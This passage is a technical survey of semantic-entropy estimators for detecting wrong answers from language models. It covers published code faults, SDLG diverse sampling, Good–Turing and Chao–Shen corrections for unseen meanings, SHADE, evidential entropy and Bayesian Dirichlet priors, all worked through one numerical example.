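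The true cluster probabilities are unknown, but substituting the distinct-string sums gives an average surprise of 1.606 over the ten answers. A sum over some of a meaning's strings cannot exceed the meaning's full probability, so each surprise is at least as large as the true one. Over many samples, the average therefore cannot fall below the true entropy, while the discrete estimate cannot exceed it on average. In the worked example the two estimates are 1.089 and 1.606, with 1.429 between them. They bracket the true entropy on average but not in every sample, and the gap widens when the model has many ways to phrase each meaning, because the upper estimate then approaches the entropy over strings.

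As a replacement for the 2023 formula, Aichberger and colleagues weight each cluster's log by the cluster's probability, as the definition of entropy requires. In an appendix they add that results improved for every method when they used rescaled weights outside the logarithm and the raw sums inside it:

−Σ w(m) log q(m)

This equals the entropy of the weights minus the logarithm of the total probability sampled. For the worked example, with distinct strings and without length normalisation, it is 0.973 + 0.494 = 1.467, the closest of all the weighted figures to the true value. The added term grows as the sample covers less of the model's probability, which is information that rescaling discards. However, it grows in the same way whether the unseen answers have new meanings or only new wordings. If all of a model's answers share one meaning, with 100 wordings of probability 0.01 each, and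 a sample contains ten of those wordings, the term is 2.303 although the true semantic entropy is zero.

### What the published code computes

Ciosek and colleagues, who built on the code for Farquhar and colleagues' *Nature* paper, describe that paper's main estimator as a rescaled sum of length-normalised scores. They write the sum over a set of strings, which would count a repeated answer once, but the underlying list of answers can contain repeats. We therefore can't tell from the formula whether the *Nature* scores follow the 0.978 or the 1.295 version.

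They also found two faults in the code that generates and groups the answers, and fixed both for their own experiments. The first put identical strings into different clusters, because the entailment model sometimes did not classify a string as entailing itself. If a model gives the same string ten times and the code splits off one copy, counting gives an entropy of 0.325 instead of zero. The distinct-string sum gives 0.693, because each cluster then contains the same string with the same probability.

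The second fault was that the code left out the probability of the special token that ends an answer. For "Paris", it recorded the probability that the answer starts with "Paris", which includes every longer answer with the same beginning. Suppose a model starts with "Paris" with probability 0.9, then stops half the time and continues to "Paris, France" the other half. Each complete answer has probability 0.45, but the code records 0.9 for the short one and 0.45 for the long one, which add up to 1.35. The error gives too much weight to short answers that begin longer ones, and it explains why Ciosek and colleagues saw totals above one. They describe the first fault as rare and the excess totals as occasional, so the faults probably changed the published averages little.

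LM-Polygraph is a widely used open-source library of uncertainty measures. Its *Source code for lm_polygraph.estimators.semantic_entropy* by default adds the probability of every sampled copy of an answer, including repeats, without rescaling or normalising for length. It then averages the negative logarithm of the cluster sums over the ten answers, which gives 0.854 for the worked example. A's sum is 1.40, so its "surprise" is negative. For a sample of ten identical strings, the whole score is −2.197 if the string has probability 0.9 and −1.099 if it has probability 0.3.

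Those numbers make no sense as estimates of an entropy, and they fall by log n as the sample size n grows. They may still be useful for ranking. The discrete and rescaled estimators give zero to both of these unanimous samples, while LM-Polygraph's default gives the lower score to the model that is more certain of its answer.

One option in the same code switches to distinct strings and gives the 1.606 of the upper bracket. Another replaces probabilities with cluster frequencies and gives the discrete estimate. A third, labelled "direct", should compute the sum over clusters that Aichberger and colleagues propose, but its loop runs over the answers, so it counts each cluster's term once for every answer in the cluster. For the worked example, it gives 2.943 with frequencies, instead of the formula's 1.089, and −2.044 with the default sums.

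| Version | Copies of a string | Estimate for the ten answers |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaled sum of probabilities | once | 0.973 |
| Rescaled sum of probabilities | every copy | 0.512 |
| Rescaled sum, length-normalised | once | 1.295 |
| Rescaled sum, length-normalised | every copy | 0.978 |
| Average log over clusters (2023 code) | once | 2.339 |
| Average log over answers | once | 1.606 |
| Average log over answers (LM-Polygraph default) | every copy | 0.854 |
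| Rescaled weights, raw sums in the logarithm | once | 1.467 |
| Discrete estimate, for comparison | not applicable | 1.089 |
| True semantic entropy | not applicable | 1.429 |

One sample is not enough to rank the methods, but in this one the choice of version changes the result more than the correction for missing meanings does. Length normalisation is one of the choices that software sets for the user. CVS Health's *Semantic Entropy* documentation, for another library, lists it as on by default and recommends it for longer responses, whereas LM-Polygraph's semantic entropy doesn't use it.

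### Searching for other meanings on purpose

The distinct-string sum does not depend on how each string was found. In the worked example, four of the ten model runs repeated an earlier string and so added nothing to the sum. Someone who has the probabilities could use those runs to look for different answers instead.

Counting breaks down if one does this, because the shares then describe the search and not the model. Importance sampling corrects for it. Draw N answers from some other distribution q, the proposal, and give each answer a weight of p/q:

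p(m) ≈ (1/N) Σ p(y)/q(y), over the sampled answers y with meaning m

Each string is drawn with probability q(y) and adds p(y)/q(y) when it is, so its average contribution is p(y). The estimate is therefore unbiased, provided that q can produce every string that p can.

Meaning E in the worked example has probability 0.05, and ordinary samples of ten answers miss it 60% of the time. If the proposal produces E with probability 0.25, only 6% of samples miss it. Each appearance then counts as 0.05/0.25 = 0.2 of an answer, and the standard error of E's estimated probability falls from 0.069 to 0.027. The drawback is that the proposal must draw the common meanings less often, so each of their appearances has to count for more.

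### Semantically Diverse Language Generation

Aichberger and colleagues built such a proposal, Semantically Diverse Language Generation (SDLG). It starts from one answer and searches for the single word whose replacement would be most likely to change the meaning.

To find out, SDLG feeds the answer to an entailment model twice, as both premise and conclusion. The entailment model naturally predicts that the answer entails itself. SDLG then computes the gradient that would push the prediction towards "contradiction". This gradient shows how the numerical representation of each token would have to change for the answer to contradict the original. Three scores follow from it and from the language model:

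- The attribution score measures how much a token contributes to the meaning. It is the length of the vector obtained by multiplying the token's representation, element by element, with the gradient.
- The substitution score measures whether replacing the token by a particular alternative would move the representation in the right direction. It is the cosine similarity between that change and the gradient.
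- The importance score is the probability that the language model gives the alternative at that point in the answer.

SDLG averages the three scores and ranks all pairs of original and replacement tokens. For the second answer, it makes the top-ranked replacement, discards everything after it, and lets the language model generate the rest as usual. The third answer uses the second-ranked pair, and so on. Only tokens that begin a word are eligible, and SDLG skips alternatives with a probability below 0.001.

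In the paper's illustration, the question is who proposed the theory of relativity and the first answer is "Albert Einstein did." The best replacement changes "Einstein" to "Schweitzer". An uncertain model might then credit Schweitzer with the theory, which would form a new cluster. A confident model might write that Schweitzer didn't propose it but Einstein did, which keeps the original meaning. The method tests whether a model returns to its answer after the word is replaced.

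SDLG forces one token and lets the language model choose the rest, so the weight p/q is the probability that the model would have chosen the forced token on its own. If "Schweitzer" had a probability of 0.02, the new answer gets a weight of 0.02. In the best case, where a single token determines the meaning, forcing each alternative and weighting it by its probability recovers the distribution over meanings exactly.

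The derivation assumes that SDLG would alter the same position in every possible first answer with the same beginning, which Aichberger and colleagues call a strong assumption in need of further investigation. A single run can also give the wrong weights. Suppose a model begins a date with July with probability 0.6 and with August with probability 0.4. After "July" it is equally likely to write 4 or 2, and after "August" it always writes 2. If the first answer is July 4, SDLG weights July 2 at 0.5 and August 2 at 0.4, but their true probabilities are 0.3 and 0.4. The weight for July 2 omits the 0.6 probability of beginning with July. The derivation includes this factor by averaging over all first answers, 60% of which begin with July, but a single run has only one first answer.

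### What deliberate search achieved

The experiments used four OPT models, an older open family, with 2.7 to 30 billion parameters. The question sets were CoQA, TriviaQA and TruthfulQA, which has about 800 questions that invite common misconceptions. Every method used ten answers per question, including the answer being evaluated. The researchers tuned the ordinary method's sampling temperature for each dataset, which made the comparison fairer, and marked answers right or wrong by word overlap with reference answers.

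| Method | TruthfulQA | CoQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling, 2023 formula | 0.405–0.512 | 0.717–0.745 | 0.781–0.824 |
| Ordinary sampling, revised formula | 0.781–0.896 | 0.744–0.767 | 0.804–0.838 |
| Diverse beam search, revised formula | 0.637–0.819 | 0.697–0.720 | 0.808–0.841 |
| SDLG, revised formula | 0.881–0.956 | 0.744–0.768 | 0.809–0.845 |

The entries are the lowest and highest AUROC across the four models. Changing the formula improved AUROC more than changing the sampling method did. On TruthfulQA, the 2023 formula did worse than guessing for three of the four models and barely better for the fourth, while the revised formula reached at least 0.781 with ordinary sampling. SDLG then added between 0.06 and 0.10. It added less than 0.01 for every model on TriviaQA, and on CoQA the change ranged from −0.005 to +0.002.

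On CoQA, SDLG worked as designed, finding 74% more clusters after ten answers than ordinary sampling did at its best temperature, but the extra clusters hardly changed the detection of wrong answers. Many of them probably had too little probability to change the entropy much. Others may have appeared as often for right answers as for wrong ones.

The TruthfulQA question about the Declaration of Independence is an example of the opposite kind. All five ordinary samples gave July 4, so any entropy estimate from their clusters is zero, and the answer key marks that date as wrong. SDLG's search found five alternatives that ordinary sampling missed: August 2, July 2, July 8, July 9 and September 17. How much they raise the entropy depends entirely on their weights.

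SDLG also needed less computation. It keeps the part of the answer before the replaced word, so the language model generates less text. This saved at least 15% of the arithmetic operations on TruthfulQA, 21% on TriviaQA and 33% on CoQA. The entailment model adds a little computation, but it is tiny compared with the language model. SDLG steers each alternative away from the first answer but ignores the other alternatives, so two of them can have the same meaning.

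### Steering every token, or none at random

A proposal could steer the whole answer instead of one word, for example by lowering the probability of any token that leads back to a meaning already in the sample. The importance weight is then a product of one ratio per token, so small changes compound. If steering changes each token's probability by 10%, the weight of a thirty-token answer can lie anywhere between 0.04 and 17. A few answers then determine the estimate, which removes much of the advantage of finding more meanings. Steering therefore works best when it changes the probabilities of few tokens or stops once an answer has taken a new direction.

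Beam search is deterministic. It extends several partial answers in parallel, keeps the most probable ones at each step, and returns a list of different strings. There is no proposal distribution and so no ratio p/q, but the distinct-string sum still applies. For a fixed number of strings, the most probable ones cover the most of the model's probability, and beam search tries to find them. This can work well for short answers, because a few strings contain most of the probability. When answers are sentences, the most probable strings may all be rewordings of one meaning, and the model then appears to have only one answer.

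Diverse beam search counters this by penalising groups of beams that resemble each other. In experiments by Aichberger and colleagues, it beat ordinary sampling on TriviaQA for all four models, but by at most 0.006. It did worse by 0.04 to 0.05 on CoQA and by 0.08 to 0.16 on TruthfulQA, where the answers are whole sentences. The penalty favours different wording, but rewording a long answer often leaves its meaning unchanged.

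## Correcting the counts for meanings not yet seen

The discrete estimator and the rescaled weights give no probability to meanings missing from the sample. In the worked example, a sample of ten answers misses two of the six meanings on average, and the missed meanings have an average combined probability of 0.152. The combined probability of the meanings a sample misses is its missing mass, and one minus the missing mass is the sample coverage. The ten answers drawn in the example missed E and F, so their missing mass is 0.10 and their coverage is 0.90.

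To show how easily such gaps arise, McCabe and colleagues assume that the probabilities of the meanings are proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, as species abundances are in some ecological models. With five meanings, the rarest has a probability of 0.088 and should appear less than once in ten answers on average. Ecologists have the same problem when they estimate diversity from a limited catch, and the usual correction for semantic entropy comes from ecology.

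### Estimating the missing mass from singletons

According to *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023), the problem goes back to the work of Alan Turing and Irving J. Good at Bletchley Park in the 1940s. Biologists now use the missing mass to decide how many more genomes they need to sequence. The Good–Turing estimate is

M̂ = f₁/n

where f₁ is the number of singletons, meanings that appear exactly once in the n answers. C and D are singletons in the worked example, so the estimated missing mass is 2/10 = 0.2 and the estimated coverage Ĉ is 0.8.

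In a sample of ten answers, an answer's meaning is absent from the other nine only if the answer is a singleton, because any larger cluster contains another answer with the same meaning. The share of answers whose meaning is absent from the other nine is therefore exactly f₁/n. Since the answers are independent, this share is an unbiased estimate of the chance that a new answer has a meaning not found in nine earlier ones.

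On average, the estimate therefore equals the missing mass after nine answers, which is slightly higher than the missing mass after ten. In the worked example, the estimate averages 0.168 and the missing mass after ten answers averages 0.152. For n answers, the difference between the two averages never exceeds 1/n. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) uses this small difference to relate the missing mass to the elements that occur only once in a model's training data.

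The estimate from a single sample is much less reliable than the average estimate over many samples. The example's estimate of 0.2 is twice the true missing mass of 0.1. With ten answers, the estimate can only be a multiple of 0.1, and 0.9 is impossible, because if nine answers each have a meaning of their own, so does the tenth. The missing mass itself also varies from sample to sample. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* gives a bound of exp(−ε²n) on the chance that, with n answers, the missing mass exceeds its average by ε or more. This bound is weak when there are few answers. For ε = 0.3, it is 0.0001 with 100 answers but 0.41 with ten.

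*On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (2015) shows that no estimator of the missing mass can achieve a small relative error for every distribution. Good–Turing works when the probabilities of rare outcomes decline slowly, as in a power law, and fails when they decline geometrically, each being a fixed fraction of the one before. The paper attributes this failure to the problem, not to the formula. Which case applies to a language model's answers probably depends on the question.

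### The Chao–Shen estimator

Anne Chao and Tsung-Jen Shen published their entropy estimator in 2003 to measure species diversity when a sample misses some species. It changes the discrete estimate in two ways.

The shares of the observed clusters sum to one, although the observed meanings have only part of the model's probability. Chao and Shen therefore multiply each share by the estimated coverage:

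p̃ᵢ = Ĉ nᵢ/n

In the example, the shares of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 shrink to 0.48, 0.16, 0.08 and 0.08, leaving 0.2 for unseen meanings. Summing −p̃ log p̃ at this point gives 1.050, even lower than the discrete estimate of 1.089, because the sum still has no terms for the unseen meanings.

The rest of the correction comes from the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, a method from survey statistics. When each item in a population has a known chance π of entering a sample, the estimator divides each sampled item's value by that item's π and sums the results to estimate the population total. An item that enters half of all samples counts double when it appears, so its average contribution equals its true value.

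A meaning with probability p appears at least once in n answers with probability π = 1 − (1−p)ⁿ. If its contribution to the entropy, f(p) = −p log p, counts as f(p)/π when the meaning appears and as zero when it doesn't, the average is π × f(p)/π = f(p). The rare meanings in a sample thus stand in for similar ones that the sample missed. With the shrunken shares in place of the unknown probabilities, the estimator is

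Ĥ = −Σ p̃ᵢ log p̃ᵢ / (1 − (1−p̃ᵢ)ⁿ)

| Meaning | Share | Shrunken share | −p̃ log p̃ | Chance of appearing | Corrected term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.352 | 0.999 | 0.353 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.293 | 0.825 | 0.355 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.202 | 0.566 | 0.357 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.202 | 0.566 | 0.357 |
| Total | 1.0 | 0.80 | 1.050 | | 1.423 |

The result is only 0.006 below the true entropy of 1.429, partly by luck. The formula gives 1.401 with the true coverage of 0.9 instead of the estimated 0.8, so the error in the coverage estimate brought the result closer. Even the true probabilities of A, B, C and D would give 1.415 for this sample. The Horvitz–Thompson argument guarantees the right answer only on average over many samples, and only when the probabilities are exact.

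Strimmer's documentation for *entropy.ChaoShen*, the R function for this estimator, states that it is not a plug-in estimator and has no explicit underlying frequencies. The corrected terms in the table don't come from a set of probabilities that sums to one, so the estimate can exceed the maximum of log K.

### Where the correction fails

A single different answer can change the estimate a lot. If one of the six answers with meaning A had meant E instead, the clusters would have been 5, 2, 1, 1 and 1, and the estimate would have been 1.808. That is more than 1.792, the highest entropy possible with six meanings. If D's one answer had meant A, the estimate would have been 1.004. The table shows these and several other samples of ten answers.

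| Cluster sizes | Estimated coverage | Discrete | Chao–Shen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7, 3 | 1.0 | 0.611 | 0.621 |
| 7, 2, 1 | 0.9 | 0.802 | 1.004 |
| 6, 2, 1, 1 | 0.8 | 1.089 | 1.423 |
| 5, 2, 1, 1, 1 | 0.7 | 1.359 | 1.808 |
| 2 and eight singletons | 0.2 | 2.164 | 3.806 |
| ten singletons | 0 | 2.303 | undefined |

A sample with clusters of seven and three has no singletons, so its estimated coverage is one and the correction adds only 0.01. The worked example's model, whose true entropy is 1.429, could produce such a sample, with seven answers meaning A and three meaning B. The sample would have missed C, D, E and F, which have a combined probability of 0.30. A unanimous sample also has no singletons, so its estimate stays at zero.

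When all ten answers differ, the estimated coverage is zero, so every shrunken share is zero and every term is zero divided by zero. One fix is to treat only nine of the answers as singletons, which sets the coverage to 0.1 and the estimate to 4.816, the entropy of a model choosing evenly among about 120 meanings. The estimate grows without limit as the assumed coverage approaches zero, so in this case the result depends on the fix rather than the data.

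### Estimating the number of meanings

McCabe and colleagues convert Good–Turing's coverage into an estimate of the semantic alphabet size |S|, the number of meanings the model could produce, by dividing the number of observed clusters k by the coverage:

|S|_GT = k/Ĉ = kn/(n − f₁)

The worked example gives 4/0.8 = 5, but the true number is 6. Other formulas also use doubletons, the meanings that appear exactly twice. One by Chao adds f₁²/(2f₂) to k, where f₂ is the number of doubletons. In the example this gives 4 + 4/2 = 6, which happens to be right. McCabe and colleagues avoid such formulas because they are undefined for a sample without doubletons.

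Their own estimator combines |S|_GT with a quantity called U_EigV, which uses the probabilities that the entailment model assigns to each pair of answers instead of its yes-or-no verdicts. It treats the answers as points joined by links of varying strength and uses the eigenvalues of the resulting matrix to count the groups, so it equals k when the groups are perfectly separate and can be a fraction when the links are ambiguous. The hybrid alphabet size is

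- |S|_Hybrid = U_EigV, if all n answers are singletons
- |S|_Hybrid = max(|S|_GT, U_EigV), otherwise.

The hybrid entropy is the Chao–Shen formula with k/|S|_Hybrid in place of the Good–Turing coverage:

Ĥ_Hybrid = −Σ p̃ᵢ log p̃ᵢ / (1 − (1−p̃ᵢ)ⁿ), with p̃ᵢ = (k/|S|_Hybrid)(nᵢ/n)

If the entailment model is certain of every verdict in the worked example, U_EigV is 4. The maximum is then 5, the coverage is 4/5 = 0.8, and the entropy is 1.423, as before. The hybrid differs from Chao–Shen only when U_EigV exceeds |S|_GT or when every answer is a singleton. For clusters of seven and three, if ambiguous links raise U_EigV to 2.5, the coverage falls to 0.8 and the estimate rises from 0.621 to 0.691. In tests by McCabe and colleagues, the hybrid was more accurate than both the discrete estimator and Chao–Shen.

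The rule for samples made up entirely of singletons prevents the division by zero, but it can make the hybrid assign lower uncertainty to a more varied sample. U_EigV adds up one number between zero and one for each answer, so it cannot exceed ten for ten answers. Ten different answers therefore have an estimated alphabet size of at most ten, which allows for no unseen meanings. If one of them is replaced with a copy of another, eight singletons remain and the estimated alphabet size is 9 × 10/2 = 45. The entropy estimate is 3.54 for the ten different answers, whether U_EigV is 7 or 10, and 3.81 for the sample with a repeated meaning.

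### A share of meanings or a share of probability

McCabe and colleagues define coverage as k/|S|, the fraction of possible meanings that appear in the sample. The Chao–Shen formula instead needs the fraction of the model's probability that belongs to the observed meanings, which Good–Turing estimates. These fractions can differ widely. In the worked example, the sampled meanings are four of the six possible ones, or 67%, but have 90% of the probability. In the simulation by Bastos and Montalvão with 1,000 outcomes, dividing the 141 observed outcomes by their probability coverage of 0.953 gives an estimate of 148 possible outcomes.

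Dividing k by the coverage gives the correct number of meanings when all meanings are equally likely, because a third of the meanings then have a third of the total probability. More generally, it is correct when the observed meanings have the same average probability as the full set. Usually the more probable meanings appear first, so the estimate is too low even if the coverage is exact.

The confusion does no harm when |S|_GT is larger than U_EigV, because k/|S|_GT is the original Good–Turing coverage. When the hybrid uses U_EigV, however, k/U_EigV is a ratio of two different counts of groups. That ratio doesn't measure the probability of unseen meanings, although it can still improve the estimate in practice.

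Bastos and Montalvão estimate the two quantities separately. They split the outcomes into unseen, rarely seen (up to three times) and frequently seen, and estimate the entropy between and within these groups. They treat the outcomes within the unseen group as equally likely, and likewise within the rare group, so the entropy within each is the logarithm of the number of outcomes in it. A simplified version for the worked example gives the unseen group a probability of 0.2, from Good–Turing, and splits the remaining 0.8 according to the counts, with 0.32 for B, C and D together and 0.48 for A. The entropy between the groups is 1.039. With Chao's estimate of 2 unseen meanings, the entropy within the groups adds 0.2 log 2 = 0.139 for the unseen group and 0.32 log 3 = 0.352 for the rare group, for a total of 1.529. This is 0.1 too high, mainly because Good–Turing overestimated the missing mass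 in this sample.

### False singletons

These corrections count every singleton as evidence of unseen meanings, but some singletons are grouping errors. Suppose the entailment judge puts one of the six A answers in a separate cluster, perhaps because it adds a date. The clusters are then 5, 2, 1, 1 and 1. The discrete estimate rises by 0.270, from 1.089 to 1.359, and the Chao–Shen estimate by 0.385, from 1.423 to 1.808. The error adds a cluster and also lowers the estimated coverage from 0.8 to 0.7, which enlarges the terms of the other rare clusters.

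The effect matters most for questions on which the model is certain. If all ten answers have the same meaning but the judge puts two of them in separate clusters of their own, the discrete estimate is 0.639 and the Chao–Shen estimate is 1.000, although the true entropy may be zero. McCabe and colleagues acknowledge that such errors may bias the final estimate upwards. The plug-in formula biases the discrete estimate downwards, so a few such errors can improve it by accident, but a corrected estimate has less downward bias for them to offset.

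To measure how often grouping goes wrong, McCabe and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini generate 100 answers to each of their 131 questions, and a human annotator grouped the answers by meaning. On questions where the annotator found only one meaning, the small entailment model from their experiments agreed with the annotator on 89% of pairs of answers, and GPT-4o-mini, as judge, agreed on 80%. If every disagreement came from a stray answer in a cluster of its own, about six answers in a hundred would be strays at the 89% rate, and somewhat under half of all samples of ten would contain at least one false singleton. Real errors probably also include larger groups wrongly split off, which distort the coverage estimate less.

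A judge that merges different meanings lowers the estimates instead. If it puts C and D together, the worked example's clusters are 6, 2 and 2, and both singletons disappear. The discrete estimate falls from 1.089 to 0.950, while the Chao–Shen estimate falls further, from 1.423 to 1.028, so the correction magnifies grouping errors in both directions.

A genuine rare meaning can also make the correction overestimate entropy. McCabe and colleagues found three questions on which the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 gave only two meanings in 100 answers, both of which appeared among the first ten. The entropy from all 100 answers was below 0.05 each time, and the hybrid estimate was at least ten times higher. For ten answers split nine to one, the Chao–Shen formula gives 0.526. If the rare meaning has a probability of 0.005, the true entropy is 0.031. Only about 5% of samples of ten would include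 such a meaning, but when one does, the formula treats it as one of many rare meanings. McCabe and colleagues note that token probabilities help here because they show how improbable the rare answer was.

### SHADE: a fusion rule chosen by coverage

Pan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Unseen Mass*, propose the Soft-Hybrid Alphabet Dynamic Estimator (SHADE) for very small samples. Like the hybrid of McCabe and colleagues, it combines the cluster counts with the eigenvalues of a graph of answers, but the way it combines them depends on the estimated coverage.

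SHADE estimates the missing mass with a generalised Good–Turing formula, which also uses the doubletons:

M̂ = (1/n)(1 − 2.08/n^0.7) f₁ + (4.1/n^1.7) f₂

With ten answers, each singleton adds 0.058 to M̂ and each doubleton adds 0.082. The worked example has two singletons and one doubleton, so M̂ is 0.199, close to the ordinary estimate of 0.2. For ten singletons, M̂ is 0.585 instead of 1, so the alphabet size k/(1 − M̂) is defined and equals 24.1. Eight singletons and a pair now give only 20.0, which removes the hybrid's odd ranking.

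With five answers, the constants add 0.266 to the estimated missing mass for each doubleton but only 0.065 for each singleton. Five answers with different meanings therefore give a missing mass of 0.33, while clusters of 2, 2 and 1 give 0.60. This contradicts the reasoning behind Good–Turing, which treats repeated meanings as evidence that the sample already includes most of the meanings. The estimated alphabet size is about 7.4 in both cases, because the smaller number of clusters offsets the larger missing mass.

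The other ingredient is the heat-kernel trace. It uses the same kind of graph as U_EigV and sums exp(−βλ) over the graph's eigenvalues λ, where β is a positive constant. If the groups are perfectly separate and each answer counts as entailing itself, the graph has one eigenvalue of 0 for each group and the rest are 1. The trace for the worked example is then 4 + 6exp(−β), which is 6.2 for β = 1 and 4.3 for β = 3. The trace therefore overcounts the clusters even when the groups are perfectly separate, by an amount that shrinks as β grows.

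When the estimated coverage Ĉ is at or above a threshold τ, SHADE takes a weighted average:

|S| = Ĉ |S|_GGT + (1 − Ĉ) |S|_trace

Here |S|_GGT is the generalised Good–Turing alphabet size, k/Ĉ. Multiplying it by Ĉ gives k, so the Good–Turing term contributes only the observed clusters and the rule reduces to k + M̂ × |S|_trace. SHADE therefore adds a number of unseen clusters proportional to both the estimated missing mass and the trace.

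When the coverage is below τ, SHADE uses a smooth version of the maximum:

|S| = (1/α) log(exp(α|S|_GGT) + exp(α|S|_trace))

If one of the two estimates is much larger than the other, the result is close to the larger one. If they are equal, the result exceeds them by log(2)/α, so two estimates of 5 give 5.69 when α is 1. The rule is meant to keep SHADE from missing rare meanings when the sample has clearly missed a lot. Pan and colleagues chose α, β and τ once on development data but do not report the values, so the method is hard to reproduce from the paper alone.

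SHADE then adds the Miller–Madow term, (k−1)/2n, to the alphabet size. The term is a correction for entropy, but Pan and colleagues apply it to a number of meanings. They write that they subtract it, but their formula adds it. With ten answers the term is at most 0.45, so the sign makes little difference. Finally, SHADE scales the shares by k/|S| and applies the Chao–Shen formula.

For the worked example, the weighted average gives a final alphabet size between 4.9 and 6.1, depending on β, and an entropy between 1.42 and 1.45, close to the true value of 1.429. The entropy varies so little because the formula sums only over the four observed clusters, and the formula still gives zero for ten identical answers.

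### How SHADE performed

Pan and colleagues tested SHADE with four open models on five question sets. They compared its alphabet size with the number of meanings in 100 answers. The table shows the mean absolute error, in meanings.

| Answers | Observed clusters | Good–Turing and U_EigV hybrid | SHADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.18 | 3.52 | 2.86 |
| 10 | 3.65 | 3.06 | 3.01 |
| 25 | 2.66 | 2.28 | 2.05 |
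| 50 | 1.54 | 1.38 | 1.14 |

SHADE has the lowest error at every sample size, but at ten answers its error is only 0.05 lower than the hybrid's. Its error is higher with ten answers than with five. Pan and colleagues attribute such increases to the mixture of different questions and say that they occur with every method, but in their table only SHADE's error rises. SHADE's error may rise because the constants suit five answers better than ten.

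Excluding ties, SHADE's estimate was closer than the observed cluster count on 74% of questions and closer than U_EigV on 64%. With ties included, it was closer than the cluster count on 3,372 of 5,556 questions (61%), farther on 1,176 and tied on the rest.

The detection results depend on the sample size. The AUROCs below are averages over four question sets, with two ways of marking answers as wrong.

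| Answers | Entropy of the cluster shares | Number of clusters | SHADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.671 | 0.677 | 0.694 |
| 8 | 0.703 | 0.706 | 0.709 |
| 10 | 0.705 | 0.701 | 0.694 |

With five answers, SHADE is ahead of plain counting by about 0.02. With ten, plain counting is ahead by 0.01, and SHADE's average is no better than it was with five. Pan and colleagues conclude that detection depends on how well the labels can be separated as well as on the accuracy of the count.

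These differences are small, and the paper gives no margins of error for them. It also lists discrete semantic entropy as a separate method, with an average of 0.649 for ten answers, although the paper defines it by the same formula as the entropy of the cluster shares, which scored 0.705. This gap is larger than any difference between SHADE and plain counting in the table, so some unreported detail, perhaps how the answers were grouped, affects the scores more than the correction does.

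### Assigning mass to ignorance

When the model's interface returns token probabilities, a researcher can calculate the probability of the unseen answers instead of estimating it from singletons. Kunitomo-Jacquin, Marrese-Taylor and Fukuda (2025), in *On the Role of Unobserved Sequences on Sample-based Uncertainty Quantification for LLMs*, add up the probabilities of the distinct sampled strings and subtract the total from one. In the worked example, the sampled strings' probabilities add up to 0.61, so the unseen strings have a total probability of 0.39.

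This calculation requires actual probabilities, which include the probability of the token that ends each answer. In an example by Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues, a model answers "vatican" with probability 0.48 and "vatican city" with 0.32, which leaves 0.20 unobserved. Without the end token, "vatican" would have probability 0.8, and the unobserved probability would be −0.12. Length normalisation can also make the total exceed 1. In the worked example, the normalised scores of the six strings, at five tokens each, add up to 3.61.

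Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues tested the unobserved probability by itself as an uncertainty score, using Falcon-40B-Instruct on 500 trivia questions with prompts for short answers and for full sentences. The score detected wrong answers about as well as predictive entropy, which measures uncertainty over strings, and it remained effective with a single sampled answer. Semantic entropy is useless with one answer because there is only one cluster, so every question scores zero. A version of the score with length normalisation and without the end token did worst at every sample size and got worse as the sample grew.

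The score does not reflect how probability is divided among the observed answers, as Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues acknowledge. If a model gives two answers with a probability of 0.5 each and the sample contains both, no probability is unobserved, even though the model is maximally uncertain between them. The score also includes unseen wordings of meanings that the sample did contain. In the worked example, those wordings account for 0.29 of the 0.39, and only 0.10 belongs to E and F.

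*Evidential Semantic Entropy for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (Kunitomo-Jacquin, Marrese-Taylor and colleagues, 2026) includes the probability of unobserved answers in semantic entropy by using evidence theory, an extension of probability theory that Glenn Shafer set out in 1976. Ordinary probability theory divides all the probability among individual meanings, but evidence theory can also assign mass to a set of meanings without specifying how its members share it. The method assigns the probability of the unobserved answers to the set of all possible meanings, where mass represents complete ignorance.

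With the distinct-string sums of the worked example, A has a mass of 0.40, B 0.12, C 0.06 and D 0.03, and the remaining 0.39 is assigned to ignorance. The probability of A can then be anywhere from 0.40, if none of the unobserved probability belongs to it, to 0.79, if all of it does. This range includes the true value of 0.50. Rescaling the weights instead gives A 0.656, which assumes that the unobserved answers are divided among the meanings in the same proportions as the observed ones. Sets can also represent vague answers. A reply of "in July" is compatible with both July 2 and July 4, so its mass can be assigned to the set containing both dates. The 2025 paper had already called for a more direct treatment of answers that are more general or more specific versions of each other.

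Evidence theory offers several ways to turn such masses into a single number. One, from a branch of the theory called the transferable belief model, divides the mass of each set equally among its members. If the set of all meanings contains only the four observed ones, each receives another 0.0975, and the entropy of the resulting probabilities is 1.233. The entropy is 1.386 with one additional category for everything unseen, and 1.507 with all six meanings. The result therefore depends on how many meanings the researcher assumes exist.

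## Bayesian estimates: a belief about the whole distribution of meanings

The evidential entropy of the worked example ranges from 1.233 to 1.507, depending on how many meanings the researcher assumes. Bayesian estimators need a similar assumption, but theirs is a probability distribution, which they average over. Ciosek and colleagues built such an estimator for semantic entropy. Its estimate is the average entropy under the updated belief.

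Counting assigns zero probability to any meaning absent from the sample. A Bayesian belief gives every possible meaning some probability before sampling. Ten answers can lower that probability but never reduce it to zero, so ten identical answers no longer force an entropy estimate of zero. The variance of the entropy under this belief measures how uncertain the estimate is for a particular question, and a researcher can use it to decide whether to sample another answer.

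However, the estimate depends on the starting belief, and with ten answers it can depend on that belief more than on the sample.

### The Dirichlet posterior

For K possible meanings, a belief must cover every way of dividing a total probability of one into K shares, b₁ to b_K. Ciosek and colleagues use the Dirichlet distribution, whose density is proportional to

b₁^(α−1) × b₂^(α−1) × … × b_K^(α−1)

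The positive number α is the prior weight. If α is 1, every division is equally likely. Smaller values make it more likely that a few meanings have nearly all the probability, and larger values make even divisions more likely.

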